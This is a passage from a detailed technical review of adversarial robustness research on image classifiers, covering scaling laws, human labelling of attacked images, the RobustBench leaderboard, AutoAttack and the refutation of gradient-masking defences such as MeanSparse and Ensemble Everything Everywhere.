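Clean accuracy also rose, from 94.35% to 95.13% for the ViT-B/2. On ImageNet at ε = 4/255, with four million generated images, the extra term raised AutoAttack accuracy from 54.34% to 56.42% for one network and from 54.88% to 55.53% for another.

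The gain on CIFAR-10 is largest without generated images, which suggests that the features and the images supply some of the same information. Huang and colleagues emphasize how the two differ. They measured how many independent feature directions a classifier needs to keep 99% of its clean accuracy. Generated images lowered the number from 14 to 11, while the extra term without them raised it to 42.

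To check whether any network trained on noisy images would do as well, they replaced the diffusion model with an ordinary classifier that had the same type of encoder and was trained on noisy images. Robust accuracy with one million generated images fell to 62.62%, below the 63.35% without any extra term. Networks therefore seem to learn features from generating images that they don't learn from classifying them.

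Huang and colleagues also doubt that image quality is the main reason generated images work. They cite evidence that diffusion models produce images that are easier to classify than real ones, which might help a network learn simpler and more general features. Wang and colleagues had found that robust accuracy on the training images fell as they added more EDM images, and concluded that some of these images are hard to classify robustly. Both claims can be true, since an image that is easy to classify when unaltered may be hard to classify under attack. Training on equally realistic sets of easy and hard generated images would show which kind contributes more to robust accuracy.

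## 2023 to 2024: scaling laws and the limit they predict

By 2023, generated images had helped to raise the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 71%, but the networks setting the records had also become larger and trained for longer. If size was driving the gains, even larger networks might eventually close the gap. Researchers study this with scaling laws, which are formulas that relate performance to network size, training data and compute, fitted to the results of many training runs. They measure compute in floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications.

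### A first estimate from 320 networks

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 wide residual networks on CIFAR-10. They varied the network size, the loss, the number of attack steps, the length of training and whether the network also had a million generated images. The most expensive runs took about 100 times as much compute as the cheapest. They divided this range into 19 bins, took the best AutoAttack accuracy in each, and fitted a curve:

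accuracy = C × compute^0.01

C is a constant that depends on the unit of compute. Using ten times as much compute multiplies accuracy by 10^0.01, or about 1.023, and raises the electricity bill almost tenfold. For a network at 60% accuracy, that is a gain of 1.4 percentage points.

The best of the 320 networks reached 60.14%, and getting from there to 90% at this rate would take about 10^17.5 times as much compute. This estimate is rough because Debenedetti and colleagues give the exponent to only one digit. If the exponent were really 0.015, the factor would be about 10^12, and if it were 0.005, about 10^35. A curve of this kind also has no upper limit, so it can't show whether 100% is reachable.

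Debenedetti and colleagues also had trouble reproducing earlier work. They trained a WRN-70-16 with published settings and got 59.92% robust accuracy, compared with the 63.58% originally reported. They never found the cause. The difference is larger than the gain their formula predicts from a hundredfold increase in compute.

The most useful finding was that training on generated images made robust accuracy rise faster with compute. It also made network size matter more and reduced the heavy dependence on the choice of loss and on weight averaging.

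### Varying the network, the number of images and their quality

Bartoldson and colleagues ran a larger study that also varied the quality of the generated images. They trained eight wide residual networks, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, and generated seven sets of CIFAR-10 images with three generators. They ran one of the generators, EDM, with 5, 6, 7, 10 or 20 denoising steps to vary image quality.

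FID measures the quality of generated images by comparing the features that a standard image network computes for them and for real images. A perfect generator would score 0. The seven sets had FIDs ranging from 35.54, for EDM with five steps, to 1.65.

The study used 5 million to 100 million images from four of the seven training sets, and 5 million to 30 million from the other three. Training used almost every image only once, so the number of images also determined the length of training. In total, the study took 238 training runs and more than 10^22 operations.

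### The loss formula

For each run, Bartoldson and colleagues measured the TRADES loss on CIFAR-10 test images under 40-step PGD. They then fitted this formula, which they adapted from scaling laws for language models:

L = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. Each term is a separate part of the loss:

- A/N^α comes from the network's limited size and shrinks as the network grows. The fit gave A = 6.69 and α = 0.24.
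- B′/D^β comes from the limited number of images and shrinks as the training set grows. The fit gave β = 0.23. (This β is unrelated to the trade-off parameter in TRADES.)
- E′ is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited images.

Image quality affects the last two terms:

B′ = 9.89 × (1 + FID)^(−0.28)

E′ = 0.48 × (1 + FID)^0.16

Worse images raise E′, so the network can never do as well. They also lower B′, which means adding more of them helps less.

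Across the runs, accuracy was close to a linear function of the loss L: accuracy = 125.75% − 74.96% × L. The table applies this formula to Bartoldson and colleagues' largest network (366 million parameters, trained on 500 million images) and to some hypothetical cases.

| Case | Network term | Image term | E′ | Loss | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest network, FID 1.65 | 0.059 | 0.075 | 0.561 | 0.695 | 73.7% |
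| Ten times the parameters and images, FID 1.65 | 0.034 | 0.044 | 0.561 | 0.639 | 77.8% |
| Largest network, perfect generator | 0.059 | 0.099 | 0.480 | 0.638 | 78.0% |
| No limit on size or images, FID 1.65 | 0 | 0 | 0.561 | 0.561 | 83.7% |
| No limit on size or images, perfect generator | 0 | 0 | 0.480 | 0.480 | 89.8% |

AutoAttack accuracy is usually about one point lower than these figures. In the first row, E′ makes up about 80% of the loss, and neither a larger network nor more images can reduce it. A hundred times as much compute would add about four points. A perfect generator would add about the same amount with no extra compute.

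The formula also predicted the loss well for two sets of images not used in the fit, but it fitted poorly when the data included the worst images. Bartoldson and colleagues also left out networks with under 100 million parameters that had trained on more than 10 million good images, because these did worse than the formula predicted.

### Smaller networks and more images

The formula also shows how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between the network and the training set. In these experiments, training took about 7,822 × N × D operations. With good images, the network and the training set should grow at about the same rate, as researchers had already found for language models. A hundredfold increase in compute should therefore go toward a network about ten times as large and about ten times as many images. With the worst images, the same increase should go toward a network about 29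 times as large and only 3.5 times as many images.

By this measure, the 2023 record network, a WRN-70-16 with 267 million parameters and 70.69% AutoAttack accuracy, was too large for the number of images it had trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of compute to train a network with 79 million parameters on more images, and it reached 71.59%. The exact size matters little, because halving a network from its best size raises the compute needed to reach the same loss by only about 10%.

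Another of their networks was trained on 300 million generated images and no real ones, with each image used once. It had 93.27% clean accuracy and 71.7% under AutoAttack. The network had almost no opportunity to memorize images through repetition, but its accuracy still fell by more than 21 points under attack. Repetition is therefore not the main reason that robust accuracy stays so far below clean accuracy.

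Their largest network, a WRN-94-16, trained on 500 million generated images, 300 million of them distinct, plus one real image for every seven generated ones. It reached 73.71% AutoAttack accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy, and RobustBench still ranked it first in April 2026. The formula had predicted 73.7% under PGD, or a little under 73% under AutoAttack, so the network did slightly better than expected. The real images may have helped by raising the average quality of the training data.

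### How firm the predicted ceiling is

With perfect images, the formula's predicted robust accuracy levels off at about 90%, which is also Bartoldson and colleagues' estimate of human performance. They estimate that getting near that level would take about 10^30 operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest AI chips of 2024. With the published constants, the best use of that compute would be to train a network with a few trillion parameters on tens of trillions of perfect images. Training the record network took a little over 10^21 operations, about a billionth as much.

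The estimate extrapolates more than nine orders of magnitude beyond the largest runs used to fit the formula, which took about 2.5 × 10^20 operations. The conversion from loss to accuracy is also an extrapolation, since a straight line that fits losses around 0.7 may not hold at 0.48.

The formula also assumes a ceiling, because it includes a term that size and data cannot reduce. Bartoldson and colleagues tried two other fits. The first was a plain power law through the best runs, with no ceiling. The second kept a ceiling but let poor images limit the benefit of extra data sooner. For images with an FID of 1.76 and a budget of 10^25 operations, the power law gives a loss of 0.50 (88% accuracy on the same straight line), the main formula 0.61 (80%) and the second alternative 0.63 (79%).

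The three fits therefore differ by nine points at a budget far below 10^30. The evidence for slow progress is much stronger than the evidence for a ceiling at exactly 90%. To check whether a ceiling was plausible, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the images their best network got wrong.

### Attacked images that people also get wrong

Under AutoAttack, the network classified 7,371 of the 10,000 test images correctly and misclassified 2,629. Judging by its clean accuracy, it would have misclassified about 632 without an attack, so the attack caused about 2,000 of the errors.

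Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions of all 2,629 images and marked their confidence in each answer as low or high. They then labelled the originals. GPT-4, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, also labelled the attacked versions. The three people correctly labelled an average of about 1,675 attacked images (64%), and GPT-4 correctly labelled 1,160 (44%).

To estimate human accuracy on the whole test set, Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would get all of the other 7,371 images right:

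(7,371 + 1,675) / 10,000 = about 90.46%

They argue that many of the remaining images are invalid, meaning they no longer show the labelled object. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one rater did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, most raters gave the same wrong answer as the network. One attacked picture of a horse, for example, looks like a dog. The other invalid images show no clear object.

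Leaving out the 727 invalid images changes the results as follows:

| | All 10,000 images | The 9,273 other images |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Human estimate | 90.46% | 96.46% |
| Difference in points | 16.75 | 16.97 |

With the invalid images removed, the network still has 7,371 right answers, out of 9,273 images. The human raters lose only about 100, since they rarely recognized the invalid images. Both percentages rise by about six points, so the network remains 17 points behind. Invalid images help explain why 100% may be out of reach on this test, but not why networks do worse than people. About 72% of the network's errors were on images that at least one or two raters could still recognize.

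Invalid images may be partly a result of networks becoming more robust. A faint pattern that people don't notice is enough to fool an ordinary network. Such patterns don't fool a robust network, so the attack has to change features that people use too. Bartoldson and colleagues cite 2023 experiments by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo in which adversarial images fooled people more easily if they were made to attack a robust network. If this explanation is right, the share of invalid images could rise as networks improve, and a list of invalid images made with one network may not apply to the next.

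*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) also reports that changes within the 8/255 limit can alter the class people see. Given a short list of classes for some attacked images, participants at a lecture in Lausanne picked the class the attacker had aimed for. The demonstration was informal, and the short list probably made the wrong answer easier to choose.

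Attacks during training can create invalid images too. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that looks part horse, part dog after the ten-step PGD attack used in training. The image is still labeled "horse" during training, and Dong, Liu and Shang had blamed this kind of label noise for robust overfitting.

### What the human figure leaves out

The 90.46% figure is best read as an upper estimate of human robust accuracy. The raters never saw the 7,371 images that the network got right, and they might have misread some of them. More importantly, AutoAttack searched for changes that would fool the network, and some of these also fooled people. A search aimed at people might find other changes within the same limit that fool them more often. GPT-4's 44% doesn't mean that it is more robust than the network, because the attack wasn't aimed at GPT-4 either.

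The attack caused only some of the raters' errors. Their average accuracy on the attacked images was 25% lower than on the originals, so they also got more than a tenth of the originals wrong. They would score about 96% or 97% on the unaltered test set, under the same assumption about the other 7,371 images, so the attack accounts for only about six or seven of the ten points by which they fall short of a perfect score.

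The count of 727 invalid images is also uncertain because only three people, all from the research team, rated the images. More careful or better trained raters might recognize some of the 727, and other raters might misclassify images that the team got right.

The close match between the human estimate and the predicted ceiling is suggestive, but it may be partly luck. The formula does not account for which images are invalid. The ceiling also falls to 84% with the best generator in the study, or to 87% with perfect images in the alternative fit that has a ceiling. A network that classified every valid image correctly would score 92.7%, plus any lucky guesses on the invalid ones.

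### A billion photographs instead of 50,000

All of these estimates come from CIFAR-10, where every generated image derives from the same 50,000 photographs. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, tried ImageNet with far more real images. (They are a different team from those behind ReBAT and the EDM experiments.)

AdvXL makes such training practical by reducing the compute it needs. The network first trains for a long time on shrunken images, usually with a one-step attack, and then briefly on full-size images with a three-step attack. For a medium-sized vision transformer, this second stage raised robust accuracy from 39.3% to 52.5%.

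Most web photographs have captions rather than class labels. For these, the network learns to match each attacked image to its caption, using a text model from CLIP, a system that relates pictures to descriptions. The table shows some results at ε = 4/255. Robust accuracy is measured under 20-step PGD, and compute is relative to the first row.

| Network | Images added to ImageNet | Compute | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
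|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | None | 1 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | None | 3.4 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H/14 | None | 11 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | 13 million, same training length | 3.4 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | 13 million, longer training | 7 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-H/14 | 13 million, longer training | 16 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | 400 million | 18 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | 1.3 billion | 77 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

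Moving from ViT-L/16 to the larger ViT-H/14 added 0.2 points of robust accuracy when the models trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images alone, and 2.2 points when they trained on 13 million more. This agrees with Bartoldson and colleagues' conclusion that the network and the training set should grow together. More varied images also raised the ViT-L/16 from 54.7% to 56.1% when the length of training stayed the same.

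The largest network, with a billion parameters, reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack. The previous best was 59.6%, from a network trained with about a twelfth as much compute. Wang and colleagues saw no sign that the gains were levelling off.

On ImageNet, each tenfold increase in compute added about eight points between the first and last rows of the table. On CIFAR-10, the loss formula predicts a gain of about two points from using ten times the record network's compute. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the ImageNet networks started from a lower accuracy and faced smaller changes to each image. But the difference supports the view that new photographs contribute something that more images from the same generator do not.

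These results don't contradict a ceiling near 90%, because the experiments didn't come close enough to test it. The largest ImageNet network has 83.9% clean accuracy, and its robust accuracy can't exceed that.

### Later results, 2025 and 2026

Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) tested a different type of network in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, training vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with 50 million EDM images. Their larger network, ViT-L/2, reached 72.17% accuracy under AutoAttack after 2,000 epochs, or 100 million training images counting repeats. Another ViT-L/2, trained for 10,000 epochs, or 500 million images, reached 74.97%, with 95.76% clean accuracy.

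That is a gain of 2.8 points. The loss formula, which Bartoldson and colleagues had fitted only to wide residual networks, gives 2.5 points for the same increase. At both lengths, the transformer scored about three points higher than the formula gives for a wide residual network of similar size. A better design seems to raise the whole curve without making it much steeper, but the evidence is only two runs, and they reused images, while the runs behind the formula mostly did not.

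The new optimizer used to train the transformers does not alone explain the improvement. When Wu and colleagues used it on a wide residual network, AutoAttack accuracy rose only from 67.31% to 67.42%.

On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, their best network reached only 44.07% at the same attack limit, so a ceiling estimated on one dataset can't be assumed to apply to the other.

On ImageNet, generated images can now match web photographs as training data. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, reached 71.54% under AutoAttack, half a percentage point above AdvXL's billion-parameter network. The loss began to oscillate during training and the network then overfitted, so they had to adjust the training method. Large numbers of generated images ended robust overfitting on CIFAR-10, but evidently are not always enough to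 prevent it on a harder dataset.

The gains from generated images may also be partly specific to the benchmark. In *Rethinking RobustBench*, Pan, Tang and colleagues point out that large sets of generated images can closely resemble the test images in their features, and investigate whether this inflates robust accuracy. If it does, the scaling formula may overstate the benefit of better generators on new photographs.

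Model size seems to help more in an experiment with language models. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) analysed spam classifiers built from the Pythia family of language models and estimated how much adversarial training each needed to bring a strong attack's success rate below 10%. The compute required grew with model size N as N^0.60, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. It was about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model and 0.03% for the largest.

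These language models had learned from large amounts of ordinary text before adversarial training, while the CIFAR-10 networks were trained from scratch. The target was also resistance to one particular attack. No model of any size reached that target when trained on a weaker attack that used random pieces of text, so a larger model did not make up for a poor search for attacks during training.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra compute at inference can greatly improve robustness, but only if training has prepared the model to apply its security instructions to attacked inputs. The experiments mostly used small vision-language models, so they don't show whether extra inference compute would raise the limit on robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 classifiers.

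## 2018 to 2026: the leaderboard record

### Why researchers needed a common test

Until 2020, researchers usually tested a new defence with attacks they had picked themselves, and others often broke it soon after publication. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke several published defences in 2018 and argued for adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for a particular defence. Researchers then began to run adaptive attacks on their own new defences. But as Croce and colleagues recount, Tramèr and colleagues found in 2020 that better adaptive attacks still broke many of these defences.

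Some of the failures are still on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table. Four of its 98 defences have less than 2% accuracy under AutoAttack, including one from ICCV 2019 (0.28%) and one from ICLR 2020 (0.26%). All four have between 89% and 94% clean accuracy, so their weakness shows only under a strong attack.

### The four attacks

AutoAttack runs four attacks in a fixed order. Each one tries only the images that the earlier ones failed to break.

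1. APGD with the cross-entropy loss is a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, so nobody has to tune it for each network.
2. APGD with the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss makes the same search with a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the network's scores.
3. FAB looks for the smallest change that gives the image a chosen wrong label, then checks whether that change is within the limit.
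4. Square Attack changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help. It uses only the network's outputs, with no gradients.

The DLR loss deals with the flat cross-entropy loss of very confident networks. In its basic form it is

DLR = −(score of the correct label − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

Suppose a network gives three classes scores of 8, 5 and 2, and the first class is the correct one. The DLR loss is −3/6 = −0.5, and the cross-entropy loss is about 0.05. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves the DLR loss unchanged but makes the cross-entropy loss so small that the computer rounds it to zero.

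Square Attack is a check on the other three attacks in AutoAttack. One ICLR 2020 defence used an unusual activation function and had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, and Square Attack alone accounted for more than ten points of the drop. An attack without gradients should not beat attacks that use them, so Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack with 30 random starts instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.40%. AutoAttack now gives a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below what it was after the gradient-based attacks.

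### RobustBench's entry rules

RobustBench's maintainers run AutoAttack on submitted networks themselves. They accept a classifier only if it meets three conditions:

- Its gradients with respect to the pixel values are generally not zero.
- It always gives the same output for the same image.
- It does not run an optimization procedure while classifying.

Croce and colleagues argue that defences outside these rules mostly make the attacker's search harder without making the network more robust. They accept that the rules may bias the leaderboard, but think a reliable test matters more than admitting every kind of defence. Entrants must also have a public paper and give the maintainers a copy of the trained network.

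Anyone may submit a stronger attack on a listed network. A separate column in the table gives the "best known" robust accuracy, the lowest that any attack has produced. For ordinary adversarially trained networks, this is still almost the same as the AutoAttack figure after several years of attempts. On the network from Mądry's group, the best and second-best attacks differed by 0.03 points. A newer attack called MALT lowered the top RobustBench result on CIFAR-100 from 42.67% to 42.66%.

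### The best result by year

The table gives the highest best-known robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 for each year of publication. The figures up to 2024 come from RobustBench, and the 2025 figure is for Wu and colleagues' vision transformer, which is not on the leaderboard. "Gain" is the increase over the previous record.

| Year | Network | Added training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gain in points |
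|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | WRN-34-10 | None | 87.14% | 44.04% | – |
| 2019 | WRN-28-10 | Web photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% | 15.49 |
| 2020 | WRN-70-16 | Web photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% | 6.34 |
| 2021 | WRN-70-16 | Web photographs | 92.23% | 66.56% | 0.69 |
| 2022 | No new record | – | – | – | 0 |
| 2023 | Modified WRN-70-16 | 50 million generated | 93.27% | 71.07% | 4.51 |
| 2024 | WRN-94-16 | 300 million generated | 93.68% | 73.71% | 2.64 |
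| 2025 | ViT-L/2 | 50 million generated | 95.76% | 74.97% | 1.26 |

The first row shows the network from Mądry's group. In 2023, Peng and colleagues changed the design of the wide residual network and beat the earlier record of 70.69% by about 0.4 points.

Robust accuracy rose by almost 11 points a year from 2018 to 2020, but by about two points a year from 2020 to 2024. Clean accuracy rose by 6.5 points between 2018 and 2024. The share of images on which the attack turns a right answer into a wrong one fell from 43.1% in 2018 to 20.0% in 2024, then rose slightly to 20.8% in 2025.

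The 2025 gain therefore comes from better clean accuracy. Of the images each network labels correctly when they are unaltered, the 2024 network still labels 78.7% correctly under attack, and the 2025 network 78.3%. The same thing happened on CIFAR-100, where Wu and colleagues raised clean accuracy from 75.22% to 82.45% but robust accuracy only from 42.66% to 44.07%. The share of correctly labeled images that were still labeled correctly under attack fell from about 57% to 53%.

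### How much came from added images

The best leaderboard network trained only on CIFAR-10's own 50,000 images has 58.09% robust accuracy and 86.10% clean accuracy. All 37 entries above it used web photographs or generated images. So better training on the original images accounts for about 14 of the 29.7 points gained between 2018 and 2024. The other 15.6 came from added images and the larger networks and longer training that those images make worthwhile.

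Larger networks seem to help little without added images. Two WRN-70-16 networks trained on the original images alone reached 57.14% and 57.61%, slightly below the 58.09% record set by the smaller WRN-34-20.

Wu and colleagues' experiments also support this. They trained a medium-sized vision transformer for 1,000 epochs with different mixtures of real and generated images. Its accuracy under 40-step PGD was 56.85% with real images only, 73.56% with generated images only and 73.77% with nine generated images for every real one. They always used the final checkpoint, so robust overfitting probably lowered the first figure below what early stopping would have given.

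RobustBench marks an entry as using extra data only if the extra images are real, so the 73.71% network, which trained on 300 million generated images, is not marked. Bunzel counts 26.5% of the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ entries as using additional data, but a larger share trained on more than the original images.

### MeanSparse and the 75.28% record

A network using MeanSparse, a 2024 method, has the highest accuracy under AutoAttack on the leaderboard, at 75.28%. It is also the most robust network in Bunzel's comparison, which uses only AutoAttack results. But RobustBench ranks it second because an adaptive attack lowered its accuracy to 73.10%.

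MeanSparse modifies a network that has already gone through adversarial training. It adds a step that compares each internal feature a with that feature's average value μ:

new a = μ if a is within a set distance of μ, otherwise a

For example, if the average is 2.0 and the distance is 0.1, every value from 1.9 to 2.1 becomes 2.0. Small differences near the average presumably carry little information about the image, but an attacker can add up many of them, so removing them should hurt the attacker more than the classifier.

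The same step also removes gradient information that an attack could use. Moving a feature from 1.95 to 1.96 changes nothing in the rest of the network, so the gradient through that feature is zero. A gradient-based attack then gets no signal to keep moving the feature, even though a larger change would take it out of the range and change the output.

The standard answer is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real network to get its output, but when it computes the gradient it replaces the troublesome step with a smooth one, such as leaving a unchanged. RobustBench lists BPDA results for three MeanSparse networks:

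| Dataset and original network | Original network | MeanSparse under AutoAttack | MeanSparse under APGD with BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, modified WRN-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases the apparent gain disappeared, and the modified network was slightly less robust than the original. AutoAttack's warning had not flagged any of them, so Square Attack is not a complete safeguard against hidden gradients.

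An earlier addition to a robust network had failed in much the same way. In 2021, researchers added a neural ODE, which processes features by solving a differential equation, to a network with 66.56% robust accuracy. The new network scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but its accuracy fell to 64.20% on images computed to fool the original network.

MeanSparse also has the highest robust accuracy on ImageNet in Bunzel's comparison, 62.12% at ε = 4/255, with 78.80% clean accuracy. The robust accuracy was measured with AutoAttack, and the re-tests on CIFAR suggest that it may be too high by a point or more.

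### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, reported about 72% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without any adversarial training. With a little adversarial training, the figures rose to about 78% and 51%, well above the records of the time. The defence has three parts:

- It makes four copies of the image at resolutions from 32 × 32 down to 4 × 4 pixels, adds random noise, shifts and colour changes, and gives the network all four at once. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took the idea from the small, constant movements of the human eye.
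- It takes a prediction from many of the network's layers, because an attack that makes the final layer see a car often leaves the earlier layers seeing a dog.
- It combines these predictions by a rule called CrossMax. The rule subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score from all of that class's scores. Finally, it gives each class its third-highest result or similar, so one badly fooled layer can't decide the outcome.

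Attacks on the network also produced changes that people could interpret, such as cat-like shapes when the target was "cat". Earlier researchers had seen this in truly robust networks. Fort and Lakshminarayanan hypothesized that a model whose adversarial examples look meaningful to people will also be robust.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its published code and found that most of its robustness came from hidden gradients. The random noise gave the loss sharp peaks and dips that trap a gradient search. CrossMax added to the problem, probably because the layer that supplies a class's score changes with the image. When the researchers altered the defence so that every image was guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby, the original attack found one only 60% of the time.

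They then built a stronger attack from known techniques. They replaced CrossMax with a plain average of the layers, attacked that version, and tested the resulting images on the real defence. To deal with the noise, they averaged the gradient over up to 100 random runs. The table shows the accuracy left after each addition, at ε = 8/255:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
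| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, attacking the version without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaging over random runs | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Combined with a second team's attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The tests used only 100 images, but the fall is far too large to be due to chance. It also refutes the proposed link between meaningful changes and robustness, at least as a general rule. The defence would not have qualified for RobustBench, because its outputs are random.

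The first version of the refutation, by four of the seven researchers, had mistakenly reported accuracy close to zero. Fort examined the code and described the error in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured the 8/255 limit from the previous round's output instead of from the original image. After four rounds the changes had reached about 30.5/255, and after 20 they could reach 160/255. Fort's own attack, which applied the limit correctly, left a larger version of the defence with more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100.

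Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the error and published the corrected figures above. They now save the attacked images to disk and use a separate program to check them against the originals. They could not test the larger networks or the adversarially trained version because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released them. The 78% figure therefore relies on AutoAttack, which had overstated the released version's CIFAR-10 accuracy by about 50 points.

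According to Zhang and colleagues, adversarial training is the only kind of empirical defence that has survived this sort of scrutiny. The other surviving defences have a mathematical guarantee, either a proof for a particular network or a statistical bound from classifying many noisy copies of an image.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Bunzel compared each robust network on the leaderboard with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. Bunzel also compared the ten most robust networks on each dataset with the best ordinary classifier of any design. The losses are averages in percentage points.

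| Dataset and limit | Average clean accuracy of robust networks | Loss against similar ordinary networks | Loss of the ten most robust against the best ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 91.79% | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 87.49% | 7.6 | 5.9 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 73.12% | 8.5 | 13.1 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 66.61% | 17.5 | 21.2 |

The accuracy loss is smallest under the ℓ2 limit, which is a weaker attack, and largest on CIFAR-100. About half of the comparisons with similar networks are approximate, because nobody has published an ordinary result for exactly the same design. Using only exact matches reduces the CIFAR-100 loss to 14.0 points, but that figure covers just ten networks.

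These averages include many old and small networks. At the top of the CIFAR-10 table, the drop in clean accuracy from adversarial training has shrunk sharply. The 2018 network had 87.14% clean accuracy, almost nine points below the 96.0% of an ordinary WRN-28-10. The WRN-70-16 with 70.69% robust accuracy has 93.25% clean accuracy, about two points below the 95.34% of Bunzel's ordinary equivalent. The true gap may be somewhat larger, since only the robust network had 50 million generated images to learn from.

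Some entries lose less clean accuracy by combining a robust network with an ordinary one. MixedNUTS reaches 95.19% clean accuracy this way, and 69.71% under an attack adapted to it. Users who expect few attacks might prefer it to the network with 73.71% robust accuracy, which makes about 150 more mistakes on the 10,000 unaltered test images.

### Difficulty or departed interest

Bunzel, writing in 2026, found no network on the leaderboard newer than 2024. Progress has not stopped, however, because researchers have published better results without adding them to the leaderboard:

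| Dataset | Best on the leaderboard | Higher result published elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 74.97% (2025) |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.07% (2025) |
| ImageNet | 62.12% | 71.54% (2025) |

The difference is largest on ImageNet, where AdvXL had already reached 71.0% in 2024. The vision transformers that produced the CIFAR results have no component designed to hide gradients, so AutoAttack is probably as reliable for them as for other adversarially trained networks. At least part of the leaderboard's stall is therefore due to a lack of submissions.

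Each further point of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also takes much more computation. At the speed Wu and colleagues report, the training run behind their 74.97% result would take about 43 hours on a v4-256, a large cluster of Google's TPU chips. That is affordable for a large company but expensive for most university groups, which produced much of the early progress.

It is less clear how many researchers have moved on to other problems. If lost interest were the main cause of the slow progress, a well-funded team should be able to raise the CIFAR-10 record quickly with existing methods. The scaling formula suggests that ten times the computation used for the 73.71% network would add only about two percentage points, which gives such a team little reason to try.

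## 2017 to 2026: attacks outside the set used in training

Nearly all the robust accuracies reported so far were measured against attacks that stay within the limit used in training. A real attacker has no reason to stay within it. If a network resists changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, the attacker can instead change a few pixels by much more, rotate the image or add simulated snow.

### An MNIST network under other limits

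An ℓ1 limit caps the sum of the absolute changes to all the pixel values, so an attacker can concentrate the whole change in a few pixels. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, used this kind of attack on Mądry and colleagues' robust MNIST network within months of its publication. Other groups also tested the network under ℓ1 and ℓ2 limits. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, summarize these tests as showing that the network was no more robust than an undefended one outside the ℓ∞ limit, and sometimes less.

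They then trained MNIST networks of the same design on different attacks and measured robust accuracy on 1,000 test images:

| Training attack | ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 | ℓ1 limit of 10 | ℓ2 limit of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 12.4% | 8.5% |
| ℓ∞ | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| The same as the test attack | 91.1% | 78.5% | 71.8% |
| All three | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% |

The ℓ∞-trained network had 78.1% accuracy under ℓ2 PGD, but the Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's predictions and no gradients, cut this to 14.0%. PGD alone would not have revealed this weakness because such networks learn a thresholding step. An ℓ2 attacker can raise a black pixel past the threshold, but until the pixel crosses it, the gradient for that pixel is zero and gives PGD no information about which pixels to raise.

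The network trained on all three attacks learned the same threshold. Its accuracy was only 52.4% when the attacker could pick the best attack for each image.

### A model in which two kinds of robustness exclude each other

Tramèr and Boneh also proved that robustness to one perturbation set can rule out robustness to another. In their model, each example has a label y of +1 or −1, one strong feature and d weak ones. The strong feature equals y with a fixed probability, say 95%. Each weak feature is normally distributed with mean η × y and standard deviation 1, where η is a constant divided by √d.

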